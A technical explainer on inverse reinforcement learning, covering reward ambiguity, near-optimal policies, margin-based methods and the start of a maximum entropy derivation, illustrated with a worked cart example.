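# How inverse reinforcement learning handles many near-optimal policies in large continuous policy spaces

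## The inverse problem and why so many policies are nearly optimal

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each thing an agent does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies this function and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave two reasons to use IRL. A machine could learn a skill from someone who already has it, and a scientist could find out which reward a natural system is optimising.

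Driving is a good example of the first reason, because it is easier to show than to specify. Most people who drive well cannot say how much following distance they would give up to avoid one lane change. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) said they could drive but did not believe they could write down the reward function for driving well. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, lists people who care more about the second reason, such as labour economists who watch workers choose between job offers and health researchers who want to know how physicians trade risk against benefit.

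The demonstrator (many papers say "expert") is the person or system whose behaviour supplies the data. Looking for a reward under which that behaviour is the best available is the obvious way to infer the demonstrator's reward, but it gives only weak evidence, for several reasons that papers often conflate. One reason is that any sensible way of behaving has slight variations that do almost exactly as well, a problem that is much worse in continuous spaces, where actions and states vary smoothly.

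### The setting, and a small example

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the next state s′ comes from a probability distribution that depends only on s and a. The reward function gives each such transition a number R(s, a, s′). A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for every state. Running a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, one sequence of states and actions, and the return of a trajectory is its total discounted reward:

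R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ·R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The return of a policy is the average return of the trajectories it produces. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines these terms for finite sets of states and actions. In continuous spaces, sums over states and actions become integrals.

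It helps to have a way of describing a policy that leaves out everything irrelevant to its return. The occupancy measure is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state and action. In Kang's version it is

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where the factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to one. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, the return is the average reward under d, divided by 1 − γ. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same return whatever that reward is.

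Feature expectations are a coarser description of a policy. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a few chosen features, such as speed, distance to the next car, and whether the car is in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng define the feature expectations of a policy, μ, as the average discounted totals of those features. The return is then w·μ, where w is the vector of weights, so it depends on the policy only through μ.

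A small example can be solved on paper. A cart sits at distance x from its target, and an action a moves it to x′ = x + a. The cart starts at x = 1. Each step has a cost (reward with its sign reversed) of q·x² + r·a², where q weights distance from the target and r weights effort. The policies are a = −kx, where the gain k is the fixed fraction of the remaining distance that the cart covers at each step. There is no discounting, but the total cost is still finite because the cart settles at the target and the cost per step shrinks toward zero.

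After t steps the cart is at (1 − k)ᵗ and the next action is −k(1 − k)ᵗ. The squares form a geometric series with ratio (1 − k)², which converges for any gain between 0 and 2. The two feature expectations are therefore

total squared distance = 1 / (k(2 − k)),

total squared effort = k² / (k(2 − k)),

and weighting them by q and r gives the cost of the whole run:

J(k) = (q + r·k²) / (k(2 − k)).

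Setting the derivative to zero gives r·k² + q·k − q = 0. When q = r = 1, this becomes k² + k − 1 = 0, so the best gain is k = 0.618, with a cost of 1.618. No other policy, linear or nonlinear, has a lower cost, which is a standard result for linear dynamics with quadratic costs.

### Three separate sources of ambiguity

Many rewards fit the same policy. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so every policy has a return of zero and is optimal, including the demonstrator's. Ng and Russell call the existence of a large set of fitting rewards "degeneracy" and treat it as a key issue in all their algorithms. A milder case is multiplying a reward by a positive constant, which scales every return by the same factor and does not change the ranking of policies. For the cart, q = r = 1 and q = r = 5 both lead to k = 0.618, because only the ratio q/r affects the behaviour.

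Potential shaping is less obvious. Pick any function Φ of the state, the potential, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the discounted sum of these terms over T steps reduces to γᵀ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term approaches zero as T grows. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy that starts from s₀ by −Φ(s₀), which leaves their ranking unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping and positive rescaling preserve the optimal policy. They also proved that any other change to the reward may change the optimal policy, unless one assumes more about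 the decision process.

A shaped reward can look very different from the original. Take the cart with q = r = 1 and the potential Φ(x) = x². The cost x² + a² becomes x² − 2xa, which replaces the squared-effort term with one that depends on position and action together. Someone reading the two formulas without context would probably describe two different aims, yet the total cost of every gain between 0 and 2 is exactly J(k) + 1. The cancellation works here without discounting because the cart ends at the target, where the potential is zero.

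This ambiguity remains even with a perfect demonstrator and unlimited data, and theorems specify exactly which changes to the reward are undetectable. It is often harmless. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe IRL as "underconstrained" but count differences of scale and shaping as harmless. They are concerned about other differences between rewards, which can change what an agent does in states that the demonstrations never reached.

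Even with the reward held fixed, many policies are almost as good as the best one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) note in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that each policy can be optimal for many rewards, and that many policies lead to the same feature totals. Policies with the same feature totals score exactly the same under any reward built from those features. Near-ties are far more common, and they are unavoidable in a continuous space.

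The demonstrator may also act suboptimally. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the demonstrator is trying to optimise some reward, "without necessarily succeeding". Ziebart and colleagues had reason to worry about this when they modelled the routes of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. A model that assumed every driver took the fastest route matched at least 90% of the distance driven on only 43% of the held-out trips. The drivers may have been careless or misjudged the traffic, or they may have chosen well but cared about something besides time, such as avoiding hard left turns. We cannot tell from the routes alone whether the drivers were pursuing a different reward or pursuing the same one imperfectly.

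An observed policy doesn't identify a single reward when many policies are nearly optimal and the demonstrator might have settled for any of them. Both conditions are needed. An exactly optimal demonstrator would show us the best policy no matter how many others came close, and a slightly imperfect one would still choose it if every alternative were far worse.

The cart example isolates that effect. Its cost must have the form q·x² + r·a², with no x·a term, which rules out the shaped version above. Requiring r to be positive rules out the zero reward, and considering only the ratio q/r removes the ambiguity of scale. The ratio is then the only unknown, and exact optimality determines it. The equation for the best gain k rearranges to q/r = k²/(1 − k), which equals 1 at k = 0.618. Any later uncertainty about the ratio therefore comes from near-optimality.

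### What a tolerance of one per cent allows

The regret of a policy is how far its return falls short of the best possible return under a given reward. A policy is ε-optimal, or near-optimal, if its regret is at most ε:

(best return) − (return of the policy) ≤ ε.

In slides on the 1999 paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) remarks that potential shaping preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones. This follows from the cancellation, because if every return shifts by the same constant, the differences between returns stay the same. Rescaling the reward does change those differences, so an ε of 0.01 is meaningless without the units of the reward.

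A percentage avoids the problem of units but depends on where zero is. The cart's minimum cost is 1.618, and 1% of that is 0.016. Under the shaped cost, the minimum is 2.618 and 1% of it is 0.026, which is a looser standard for essentially the same problem. When the cost is fixed as q·x² + r·a², "within 1% of optimal" unambiguously means a total cost of at most 1.01 times the minimum.

So how much freedom does 1% give? Write k* for the best gain under the true costs. Some algebra turns the relative regret of any other gain k into an exact expression:

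J(k)/J(k*) − 1 = (k − k*)² / (k* · k · (2 − k)).

With q = r = 1 and k* = 0.618, every gain from about 0.548 to 0.693 keeps this at or below 0.01. These gains drive the cart in visibly different ways. After one step, the lowest leaves it at 0.45 and the highest at 0.31. The highest gain uses 40% more total squared effort than the lowest, and its total squared distance is 12% lower. These differences nearly cancel because both gains are close to the best trade-off between effort and distance.

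The inverse problem uses the same expression to infer q/r from k. If an observer sees the cart move with k = 0.618 and the demonstrator is exactly optimal, the ratio is 1. If the demonstrator is only within 1% of optimal, the best gain k* could lie anywhere from about 0.550 to 0.695. Since q/r = k*²/(1 − k*), the ratio could then be anything from about 0.67 to 1.58, so the demonstrator might weight effort about 1.5 times as heavily as distance, or distance about 1.58 times as heavily as effort. Observing the cart for longer does not narrow this range, because the observer already knows k exactly. Watching it from other starting points does not help either, since a different start multiplies every cost by the same factor.

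Other tolerances give the following ranges:

| Tolerance on total cost | Gains within tolerance when q/r = 1 | Ratios q/r for which k = 0.618 is within tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.611 to 0.625 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| 0.1% | 0.595 to 0.641 | 0.88 to 1.15 |
| 1% | 0.548 to 0.693 | 0.67 to 1.58 |
| 10% | 0.416 to 0.864 | 0.32 to 7.58 |

If the observer allows for 10% suboptimality, which seems reasonable for a human driver, they can infer little more than that both distance and effort matter.

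How much a range of 0.67 to 1.58 matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless when every compatible reward leads to the same outcome in the intended application. Suppose the true ratio is 1, but a learner settles on 1.58 and runs the best policy for that ratio on the same cart. Its gain is 0.695, and its cost under the true ratio is about 1.1% above the minimum. That is good enough for copying a skill, but an economist who wanted the ratio itself, as a measure of what the demonstrator cares about, would have an estimate uncertain by more than a factor of two.

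### Why the range is so wide

The cause is the shape of the cost curve at its lowest point. Near the best gain, Taylor's theorem gives

J(k) ≈ J(k*) + J′(k*)·(k − k*) + ½·J″(k*)·(k − k*)².

At a smooth minimum with room on both sides the slope J′(k*) is zero, so the leading part of the regret is the quadratic term. Small mistakes then cost very little: halve the mistake and the regret falls to a quarter. Read backwards, a tolerance of ε permits any deviation up to about

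√(2ε / J″(k*)).

For the cart with q = r = 1, the second derivative at the optimum is about 6.13. One per cent of the cost is 0.0162, so the formula gives a deviation of 0.073 in either direction, very close to the exact range. Because the deviation scales with the square root of the tolerance, cutting the tolerance in the table from 1% to 0.01% narrows the range of gains by only a factor of ten. The range of ratios scales the same way when the tolerance is small, because the ratio varies smoothly with the best gain. To infer the ratio to within 4%, an analyst has to assume that the demonstrator's cost is within 0.01% of the optimum.

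This argument holds only if the slope of the cost is zero at the best available gain. If the motor were limited to gains of 0.5 or less, the best available gain would be 0.5, where the cost is still falling as the gain increases. Regret would then grow in proportion to the distance from 0.5, and only gains from 0.483 to 0.5 would be within the 1% tolerance.

The curvature of the minimum also matters. A small second derivative means a flat direction, in which the policy can change a lot with little effect on the cost. The most common source of flatness is a part of the policy that rarely matters. For example, suppose there is a second cart with the same costs and its own gain h, but the cart starts at a distance of 0.1 from the target instead of 1. Its squared distances and efforts are all a hundred times smaller, so it contributes about 1% of the combined cost. If the main cart runs at its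 best gain, the combined cost stays within 1% of optimal for any h from about 0.17 to 1.36, even though the second cart approaches the target slowly at 0.17 and overshoots it on every step at 1.36. If the second cart starts exactly on target, it never moves, and h can be any number. In general, we can learn almost nothing from behaviour about the reward in situations that the demonstrator rarely meets.

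With many parameters, the second derivative becomes a matrix, and the ε-optimal policies fill a roughly ellipsoidal region that is short in the steep directions and long in the flat ones. A policy can use up the whole tolerance in one direction. Suppose ten identical carts each have their own gain, and their combined cost may be up to 1% above the optimum. If nine of them run at the optimal gain of 0.618, the tenth may be 10% worse than its own best, so its gain can range from 0.416 to 0.864. The bottom row of the table therefore applies to someone who observes only that cart and knows only that the demonstrator did well overall.

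The number of alternatives grows too. For n identical carts and a small tolerance ε, the volume of the ε-optimal region is proportional to ε raised to the power n/2. Policies that use more than half of the tolerance make up about 29% of the region with one cart and 97% with ten. When policies have many parameters, nearly all of those within the tolerance lie close to the region's outer edge, and each relaxation of the tolerance adds far more alternatives than there were before. This is a problem for any method that sums over all the alternatives, because the many mediocre policies can outweigh the few excellent ones. The percentages above depend on measuring volume in terms of the gains, and a different choice of parameters would weight the regions differently.

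### When the runner-up is a clear distance behind

A finite problem need not have many near-optimal policies. Suppose the cart has a switch with three settings, k = 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. With q = r = 1, their costs are 2.14, 1.62 and 1.83, so the second-best setting has a cost 13% higher than the best. A demonstrator who sticks to one setting and is within 1% of optimal must therefore choose 0.6.

The inference about the reward also differs from the continuous case. The middle setting is exactly optimal for every ratio q/r from 0.33 to 2.16, so even a perfect demonstrator leaves a wide range of ratios possible. Allowing 1% imperfection widens that range only slightly, to 0.32 to 2.34. On the continuous dial, a perfect demonstrator fixed the ratio at a single value, but allowing 1% imperfection widened it to a range from 0.67 to 1.58. Exact optimality on a continuous dial is very informative because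 the demonstrator has rejected every other gain, including those almost identical to the chosen one. The conclusion is fragile for the same reason, since rejecting a gain whose cost is only 0.01% higher is almost no evidence about the reward.

Policies that randomise need a qualification, because probabilities are continuous even when actions are not. A demonstrator could toss a weighted coin at the start and use k = 0.9 with a probability of up to about 8% while staying within 1% of optimal on average. But the regret is proportional to that probability, so a tolerance of ε permits deviations of order ε, which is much less than √ε when ε is small. Having a finite set of actions doesn't always avoid the problem, since a switch with a thousand closely spaced settings would behave almost exactly like the continuous dial.

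Most physical tasks are like the dial. A driver could always have braked a little earlier, and a robot arm could have taken a path one millimetre to the left. No reward makes the observed policy clearly better than all such alternatives, but far too many rewards make it close to optimal. To apply a standard between these two, an observer has to decide which alternatives count and how much.

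## Requiring the demonstrator to win by a margin

The first IRL methods compared the demonstrator with every alternative policy and looked for rewards under which the demonstrator's return exceeded each alternative's by a large margin. Requiring a positive margin rules out the zero reward, under which the demonstrator is optimal only because every policy earns the same return.

### Ng and Russell's linear programme

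The simplest case in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* has finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the state. Number the actions so that the demonstrator always takes a₁, and let V(s) be the return from starting in s and following the demonstrator. The agent collects the reward for being in s whatever it does next. So a₁ is the best action exactly when it leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives this as P₁V ≥ PₐV for every other action a, where Pₐ is the table of transition probabilities under a. Since V is itself a linear function of the reward, substituting for it gives the condition that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes:

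(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

These inequalities are linear in the list of rewards R, so a linear programme can search the rewards that satisfy them. A linear programme maximises a linear objective under linear constraints, and fast solvers exist. Ng and Russell's objective adds up, over the states, the gap in value between the demonstrated action and the next best one, then subtracts λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. This penalty pushes most rewards to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer states with any reward. Each reward also needs a cap on its size, because multiplying R by ten would otherwise multiply every gap by ten.

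A continuous space has too many states to write down a constraint for each one. According to slides from Brown University (2024), the analyst instead samples some states, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and bounds the weights. There may be no weights that make the demonstrator optimal at every sampled state, so the programme replaces the hard constraints with a penalty. In Martin's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this penalty counts a positive gap once and a negative gap double.

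Another version needs only trajectories. It starts with one random policy in a list of alternatives and estimates the return of each policy on the list. In each round, a linear programme finds the weights that put the demonstrator furthest ahead of the listed policies. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for those weights, and that policy joins the list for the next round. The Brown slides describe the algorithm as impractical but an important first step.

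Sampling states does not help when the actions are continuous too, because then there is no next best action. When the cart is at x = 1, the demonstrator's action is −0.618, but −0.617 is almost as good and −0.6179 is closer still. The gap is therefore zero under every reward. This leaves only the size penalty in the objective, and the reward that minimises it is zero everywhere. The gap was supposed to exclude that solution. A finite list of alternatives restores a positive gap, but its size depends on the list. With q = r = 1, raising the demonstrator's gain by 0.1 reduces the reward by 0.028, while raising it by 0.01 reduces the reward by only 0.0003.

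### Matching features without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng also compare the demonstrator with a growing list of policies, but they treat the disappearance of the gap as success. Write μ_E for the demonstrator's feature expectations and μⱼ for those of the j-th policy on the list. Each round solves

t = max over w with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 of the smallest w·(μ_E − μⱼ) on the list,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. This is the problem that a support vector machine solves when it separates one point from a set of others by the widest possible gap. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for the resulting weights and adds it to the list. Once t falls to ε or below, no weights of length 1 or less put the demonstrator more than ε ahead of every policy found, and the algorithm stops.

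A simpler variant, the projection method, needs no quadratic-programming solver. It keeps a single point in feature space that summarises the policies found so far. In each round, it moves this point to the place nearest μ_E on the line between the point and the newest policy's feature expectations. The next weight vector runs from the new point to μ_E.

When either variant stops, some mixture of the listed policies has feature expectations μ̃ within ε of μ_E. The learner can run this mixture by drawing one policy at random at the start of each trajectory and keeping to it. Then, for every weight vector of length at most 1,

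|w·μ̃ − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ̃ − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The bound holds for all such weights, including the demonstrator's true weights, so the learner's return is within ε of the demonstrator's even if the algorithm never finds the right reward. The demonstrator need not be optimal either, since the learner's regret is at most the demonstrator's regret plus ε.

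On the cart, a learner that exactly matches the demonstrator's total squared effort must use the demonstrator's gain, whatever the value of q/r. A learner with a gain of 0.63 has a total squared distance of 1.159 and a total squared effort of 0.460, compared with 1.171 and 0.447 for the demonstrator. Plotted as points, these two pairs of totals are 0.018 apart, so the costs of the two policies differ by at most 0.018 for every q and r with q² + r² ≤ 1.

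If the features miss part of the true reward, the guarantee weakens, and the learner can do worse than the demonstrator by an amount proportional to the largest missing piece. A mixture of policies can also match the demonstrator's averages without any of its policies behaving like the demonstrator. For example, choosing between 30 and 70 km/h by coin toss gives the same average speed as always driving at 50.

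Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds is at most of the order of n/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(n/((1 − γ)ε)) for n features. They also prove that

2n/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2n/δ)

demonstrated trajectories are enough to make the probability of failure at most δ. These are worst-case bounds, and the second is extremely pessimistic. With 64 features, γ = 0.99, a 5% chance of failure and an ε of 1 on returns that can reach 100, it asks for about ten million trajectories.

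The experiments needed far fewer trajectories. One used a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 square regions, a few of which carried a reward, and each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. A few sampled trajectories brought the learner close to the demonstrator's performance. A learner that copied the demonstrator's action in every state it had seen, and acted at random elsewhere, needed many more. The projection method converged slightly faster than the max-margin method.

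In a driving simulator, one of the researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including hitting as many cars as possible. The team ran 30 rounds per style and chose a policy by inspection. For the careful style, the demonstrator spent 59.8% of the time in the right lane and the learner 60.4%. The match was looser for the car-hitting style, with the demonstrator in the middle lane 47% of the time and the learner 32%. The test had no true reward, so it could show that the learner drove like the demonstrator but not that it lost little return. The weights mostly made sense, penalizing collisions in the careful style and rewarding them in the car-hitting one, although the theory doesn't guarantee this.

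### Maximum margin planning

Feature matching in this form works on one environment at a time. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted a robot to learn from paths that a person had drawn on some maps and then plan similar paths on new maps. They needed one weight vector that works across all the maps, and they did not assume that the person was really maximising any reward. For N examples, the method solves the quadratic programme

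minimise ½‖w‖² + (C/N) · Σᵢ βᵢζᵢ

subject to w·μᵢ + ζᵢ ≥ w·μᵢ(π) + Lᵢ(π) for every example i and every policy π.

Here μᵢ denotes the demonstrator's feature expectations on map i, and μᵢ(π) denotes those of an alternative policy π. The margin is the loss Lᵢ(π), which measures how much π differs from the demonstration. A path almost identical to the demonstrated one needs to be only slightly worse, and the required gap grows as the paths differ more. The slack ζᵢ allows violations of the constraint at a penalty, C sets the size of the penalty, and βᵢ corrects for examples of different lengths. The slack can also be squared, as it was in the experiments. Minimising ‖w‖ matters because large weights could otherwise satisfy any margin by magnifying small differences.

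There are too many policies to list, and in a continuous space there are infinitely many. But if the demonstrator satisfies the constraint for the policy with the largest right-hand side, the constraint holds for all the others. Finding that policy is easy when the loss is a sum of penalties lᵢ(s, a), one for each state and action the policy visits. The right-hand side is then the return of π under a modified reward, w·φ(s, a) + lᵢ(s, a), where φ(s, a) lists the features of that state and action and lᵢ(s, a) acts as a bonus for differing from the demonstrator. An ordinary planner can maximise this return, a step called loss-augmented planning.

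One way to finish is to write the planning problem itself as linear constraints, which gives a single quadratic programme whose size grows in proportion to the number of state–action pairs. Ratliff and colleagues preferred a method that could use fast planners such as A*, a standard search algorithm for shortest paths. At the solution, each slack equals the amount by which the demonstrator falls short of the loss-augmented plan. Substituting that amount for the slack removes the constraints and leaves a convex function of w, with kinks where the best alternative changes. At a kink the function has no gradient, but it has subgradients, the slopes of lines that touch it from below. With linear slack, one step is

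w ← w − α · [λw + (1/N) · Σᵢ βᵢ(μᵢ(π̂ᵢ) − μᵢ)],

where π̂ᵢ is the loss-augmented plan, α is the step size and λ controls the preference for small weights. The update makes features more attractive when the demonstrator has more of them than the plan does.

To illustrate one step on the cart, suppose the learner's current estimates are q = 1.58 and r = 1, for which the best gain is 0.695. The loss at each position x is the squared difference between the action taken and the demonstrator's action, −0.618x. The loss-augmented plan has a gain of 0.727. Its total squared distance is 0.090 lower than the demonstrator's, and its total squared effort is 0.124 higher. With a step size of 1 and λ small enough to ignore, q falls to 1.49 and r rises to 1.12. The ratio q/r drops from 1.58 to 1.33, and further steps with a shrinking step size take it towards 1.

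A small constant step size quickly brings the weights near the best solution, while step sizes that shrink like 1/t reach it, but more slowly. Ratliff and colleagues also analysed a learner that receives maps one at a time. Its total loss over n maps is at most ‖w*‖ · √(n(1 + ln n)), provided that some weight vector w* satisfies every margin without slack. This bound does not depend on the size of the map. They note that using the same fixed margin for every wrong path would give a much weaker bound that grows with the size of the domain.

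### How well it worked on maps

In the experiments, each map was a grid of cells, and the robot could move from a cell to any of its eight neighbours. One test took its features from the colours of a satellite image. A planner trained on a single demonstrated path along a road followed roads in a different region, and one trained on a single path through the trees chose routes hidden among trees.

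Another test used laser measurements from a helicopter. On regions outside the training data, the learned paths often matched the demonstrated ones, and when they differed, they still favoured roads over buildings and grass. Two alternative methods did worse. A classifier that predicted the demonstrator's next step was right 70 to 85% of the time, but its paths were poor. This is unsurprising, since if errors are independent, a classifier that is right 80% of the time has only about an 11% chance of getting ten steps in a row right. The researchers also labelled regions by hand as having low, medium or high cost and fitted a cost map to the labels. The map looked sensible but led to significantly worse plans.

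These results support using the method to imitate planning on new maps. They give little evidence about whether it recovers what the demonstrator cares about, because success was measured by similarity to the demonstrated path. The grid also allowed only finitely many moves at each cell, so the tests did not include the near-ties that arise when choices vary continuously.

### Which margins a smooth problem allows

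The shape of the margin matters much more on the continuous cart. With q = r = 1, the regret of a gain k close to the demonstrator's is about 3.07(k − 0.618)². The table compares the exact regret with three margins, for gains above 0.618:

| Distance from 0.618 | Regret | Fixed margin of 0.01 | Margin of 0.1 × distance | Margin of distance² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | fails | fails (0.001) | holds (0.0001) |
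| 0.05 | 0.0074 | fails | holds (0.005) | holds (0.0025) |
| 0.20 | 0.108 | holds | holds (0.02) | holds (0.04) |

No fixed positive margin can hold, because returns vary continuously with the gain k, so some gains always have returns within the margin of the demonstrator's. A margin proportional to the distance from the demonstrator's gain also fails, because close to that gain the loss in return is quadratic in the distance and so smaller than the margin. A margin of 0.1 times the distance fails for gains within about 0.03 of the demonstrator's. Larger reward weights shrink this range but never eliminate it.

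A margin proportional to (k − 0.618)² can hold for every k. The exact regret is 2.618(k − 0.618)²/(k(2 − k)), and k(2 − k) is at most 1, so the regret is at least c(k − 0.618)² for any c up to 2.618. A larger c would fail at k = 1, where k(2 − k) equals 1.

The loss from the worked step, the squared difference in actions, fits even better. Summed over a run, it equals (k − 0.618)²/(k(2 − k)), which is the regret divided by 2.618, so it is small exactly when the regret is small. It is also a sum over states and actions, as loss-augmented planning requires. And it adjusts to flat directions. The second cart in the earlier example starts at 0.1 instead of 1, so a squared margin in the gain would need a coefficient a hundred times smaller, while the squared difference in actions shrinks by that factor automatically.

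By contrast, the loss that Ratliff and colleagues call natural for paths counts the states that the planner visits and the demonstrator does not. On the cart, every gain other than 0.618 leads through different positions from the first step on, so the loss is the same for 0.619 as for 0.9, and it behaves like a fixed margin. Ratliff and colleagues found that smoothing the count, so that nearby paths were also acceptable, worked somewhat better on their grids. In a continuous space, some such smoothing is essential.

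Linear margins are useful when the best policy is at a limit. If the motor cannot exceed a gain of 0.5, regret grows by at least 0.89 per unit of gain below 0.5, so a linear margin with a slope smaller than 0.89 holds.

A valid margin adds no information about the ratio q/r. Any margin that holds without slack implies that the demonstrator is exactly optimal, and on the cart exact optimality already forces q/r = 1. The margin only sets the scale of the weights, so with c = 1 the smallest weights that satisfy it are q = r = 0.382. If the true ratio were 1.58 and the demonstrator were about 1% worse than optimal, the programme would still return 1, with no sign of the error.

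### Slack and the imperfect demonstrator

Slack relaxes the assumption of exact optimality. Without a margin, a slack of ζ allows the demonstrator's regret to be as large as ζ, so it is the same as the tolerance ε. A slack of 1% of the demonstrator's cost again allows ratios from 0.67 to 1.58. Adding a margin of (k − 0.618)², with the weights scaled so that the demonstrator's cost is 1.618, narrows this range to about 0.71 to 1.43. A larger coefficient on the margin narrows it further, but the analyst picks the coefficient, so the extra precision does not come from the data.

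Linear and fixed margins can both fail without slack, and adding it repairs only the linear one. With q = r = 1 and a linear margin of 0.1 times the distance, a slack of 0.0008 covers the worst violation. A fixed margin needs slack equal to the full margin plus the demonstrator's regret, because some gains are always arbitrarily close to the demonstrator's. Weights of zero make the regret zero and also minimise ‖w‖, so the programme returns the zero reward.

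A more basic objection is that an imperfect demonstrator may not win under any reward. Suppose the cart's operator overshoots the target on every step, with a gain of 1.2. A gain of 0.8 gives the same total squared distance with less than half the effort, so it scores higher than 1.2 under any reward with a positive weight on effort. If effort has no weight, the best gain is 1. Without slack, only the zero reward is left, and it cannot satisfy a positive margin because it gives every policy the same score.

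Slack keeps the problem solvable, since the programme can accept some shortfall and look for weights that keep it small. I think this works well for imitation but poorly for inference. The weights that bring the overshooting operator closest to the optimum, in percentage terms, ignore effort completely and leave the operator's cost 4.2% above the minimum. But the operator may care about effort and have a badly tuned controller. The size of the slack shows how much the chosen features fail to explain, but not whether the cause is a missing feature or a mistake.

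### What became of margins

*Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues, 2006) extended the method beyond costs that are linear in the original features. It used boosting, which builds a complicated function out of many simple ones. *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2014) moved the margin from whole policies to single actions. Its algorithm scores every action and requires the demonstrated action to outscore each alternative by a set amount. If the scores are long-run values, they imply a reward, and a penalty on the size of that reward connects decisions at different times. The algorithm never has to solve a planning problem, but its objective is no longer convex, so it may settle on a suboptimal solution.

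Feature matching is also still in use. *Non-adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning Via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) improves a policy directly by reducing the gap between the learner's features and the demonstrator's, without learning a reward function. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, by Zhang, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, returns to linear programming but estimates a set of rewards instead of choosing one.

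Two surveys from August 2026 treat the original programmes mainly as foundations. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Dong, 2026) uses Ng and Russell's work as the representative case of inverse optimisation, the general problem of finding an objective that makes a given decision optimal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) presents margins as an early principle for picking one reward out of many, and compares the loss-scaled version to estimators economists use for dynamic games.

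Rawat and Rust also repeat a 2010 criticism by Ziebart and colleagues. Margin methods assume that the demonstration is clearly the best option under a single reward, but real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, and the features always leave out something the demonstrator cared about. Rawat and Rust say these limitations led researchers to probability models, in which a demonstrator can choose a slightly worse option without contradicting the reward.

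## Modelling the demonstrator as choosing better options more often

The Boltzmann model allows the demonstrator to choose suboptimal options. It gives every option a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so good options are likely, slightly worse ones are slightly less likely, and very bad ones are rare but possible.

Ziebart and colleagues derived this model in 2008 while looking for a way to choose among the many distributions over behaviour that have the same feature expectations. They chose the one with the greatest entropy.

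### Deriving the exponential form

The entropy of a distribution p over trajectories τ is −Σ p(τ)·log p(τ). It is largest when all trajectories are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain. Maximising it subject to the feature-matching constraint gives a distribution that favours some trajectories over others only as much as the constraint requires.

Suppose for now that the dynamics are deterministic, so the actions fix the trajectory. Write f(τ) for the discounted feature totals along τ, and μ_E for the demonstrator's feature expectations. The problem is

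maximise −Σ p(τ)·log p(τ)

subject to Σ p(τ)·f(τ) = μ_E and Σ p(τ) = 1.

Give the first constraint a vector of Lagrange multipliers w and the second a multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to p(τ) to zero gives

−log p(τ) − 1 + w·f(τ) + λ = 0,

and solving for p(τ) gives

p(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·f(τ)).

The multipliers act as reward weights, because w·f(τ) is the return of τ when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Z(w) is the normaliser, the sum over all trajectories that makes the probabilities add to one. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra unit of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

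To fit the weights, an analyst maximises the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations, which is

L(w) = w·μ_E − log Z(w), up to a constant.

The gradient of the log-likelihood L is μ_E minus the feature expectations under the model. Gradient ascent therefore raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrator collects more of than the model predicts, and stops when the model's feature expectations match μ_E. The second derivative is minus the covariance matrix of f(τ) under the model. Covariance matrices are positive semidefinite, so L is concave and gradient ascent cannot get stuck at an inferior local optimum.

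This argument requires the reward to be linear in the weights. If a neural network computes the reward, the network's curvature adds another term to the second derivative. Gleave and Toyer point out that the maximum entropy justification doesn't apply in that case either, although the method still appears to work well in practice.

### Random outcomes and the soft-optimal policy

When outcomes are random, the demonstrator controls actions but not whole trajectories. The 2008 paper multiplied the exponential of each trajectory's reward by the probability of its transitions, an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) derived the same formula without the approximation. The formula gives the distribution closest to the one that the environment's dynamics produce alone, among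 those that match the demonstrator's features. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities.

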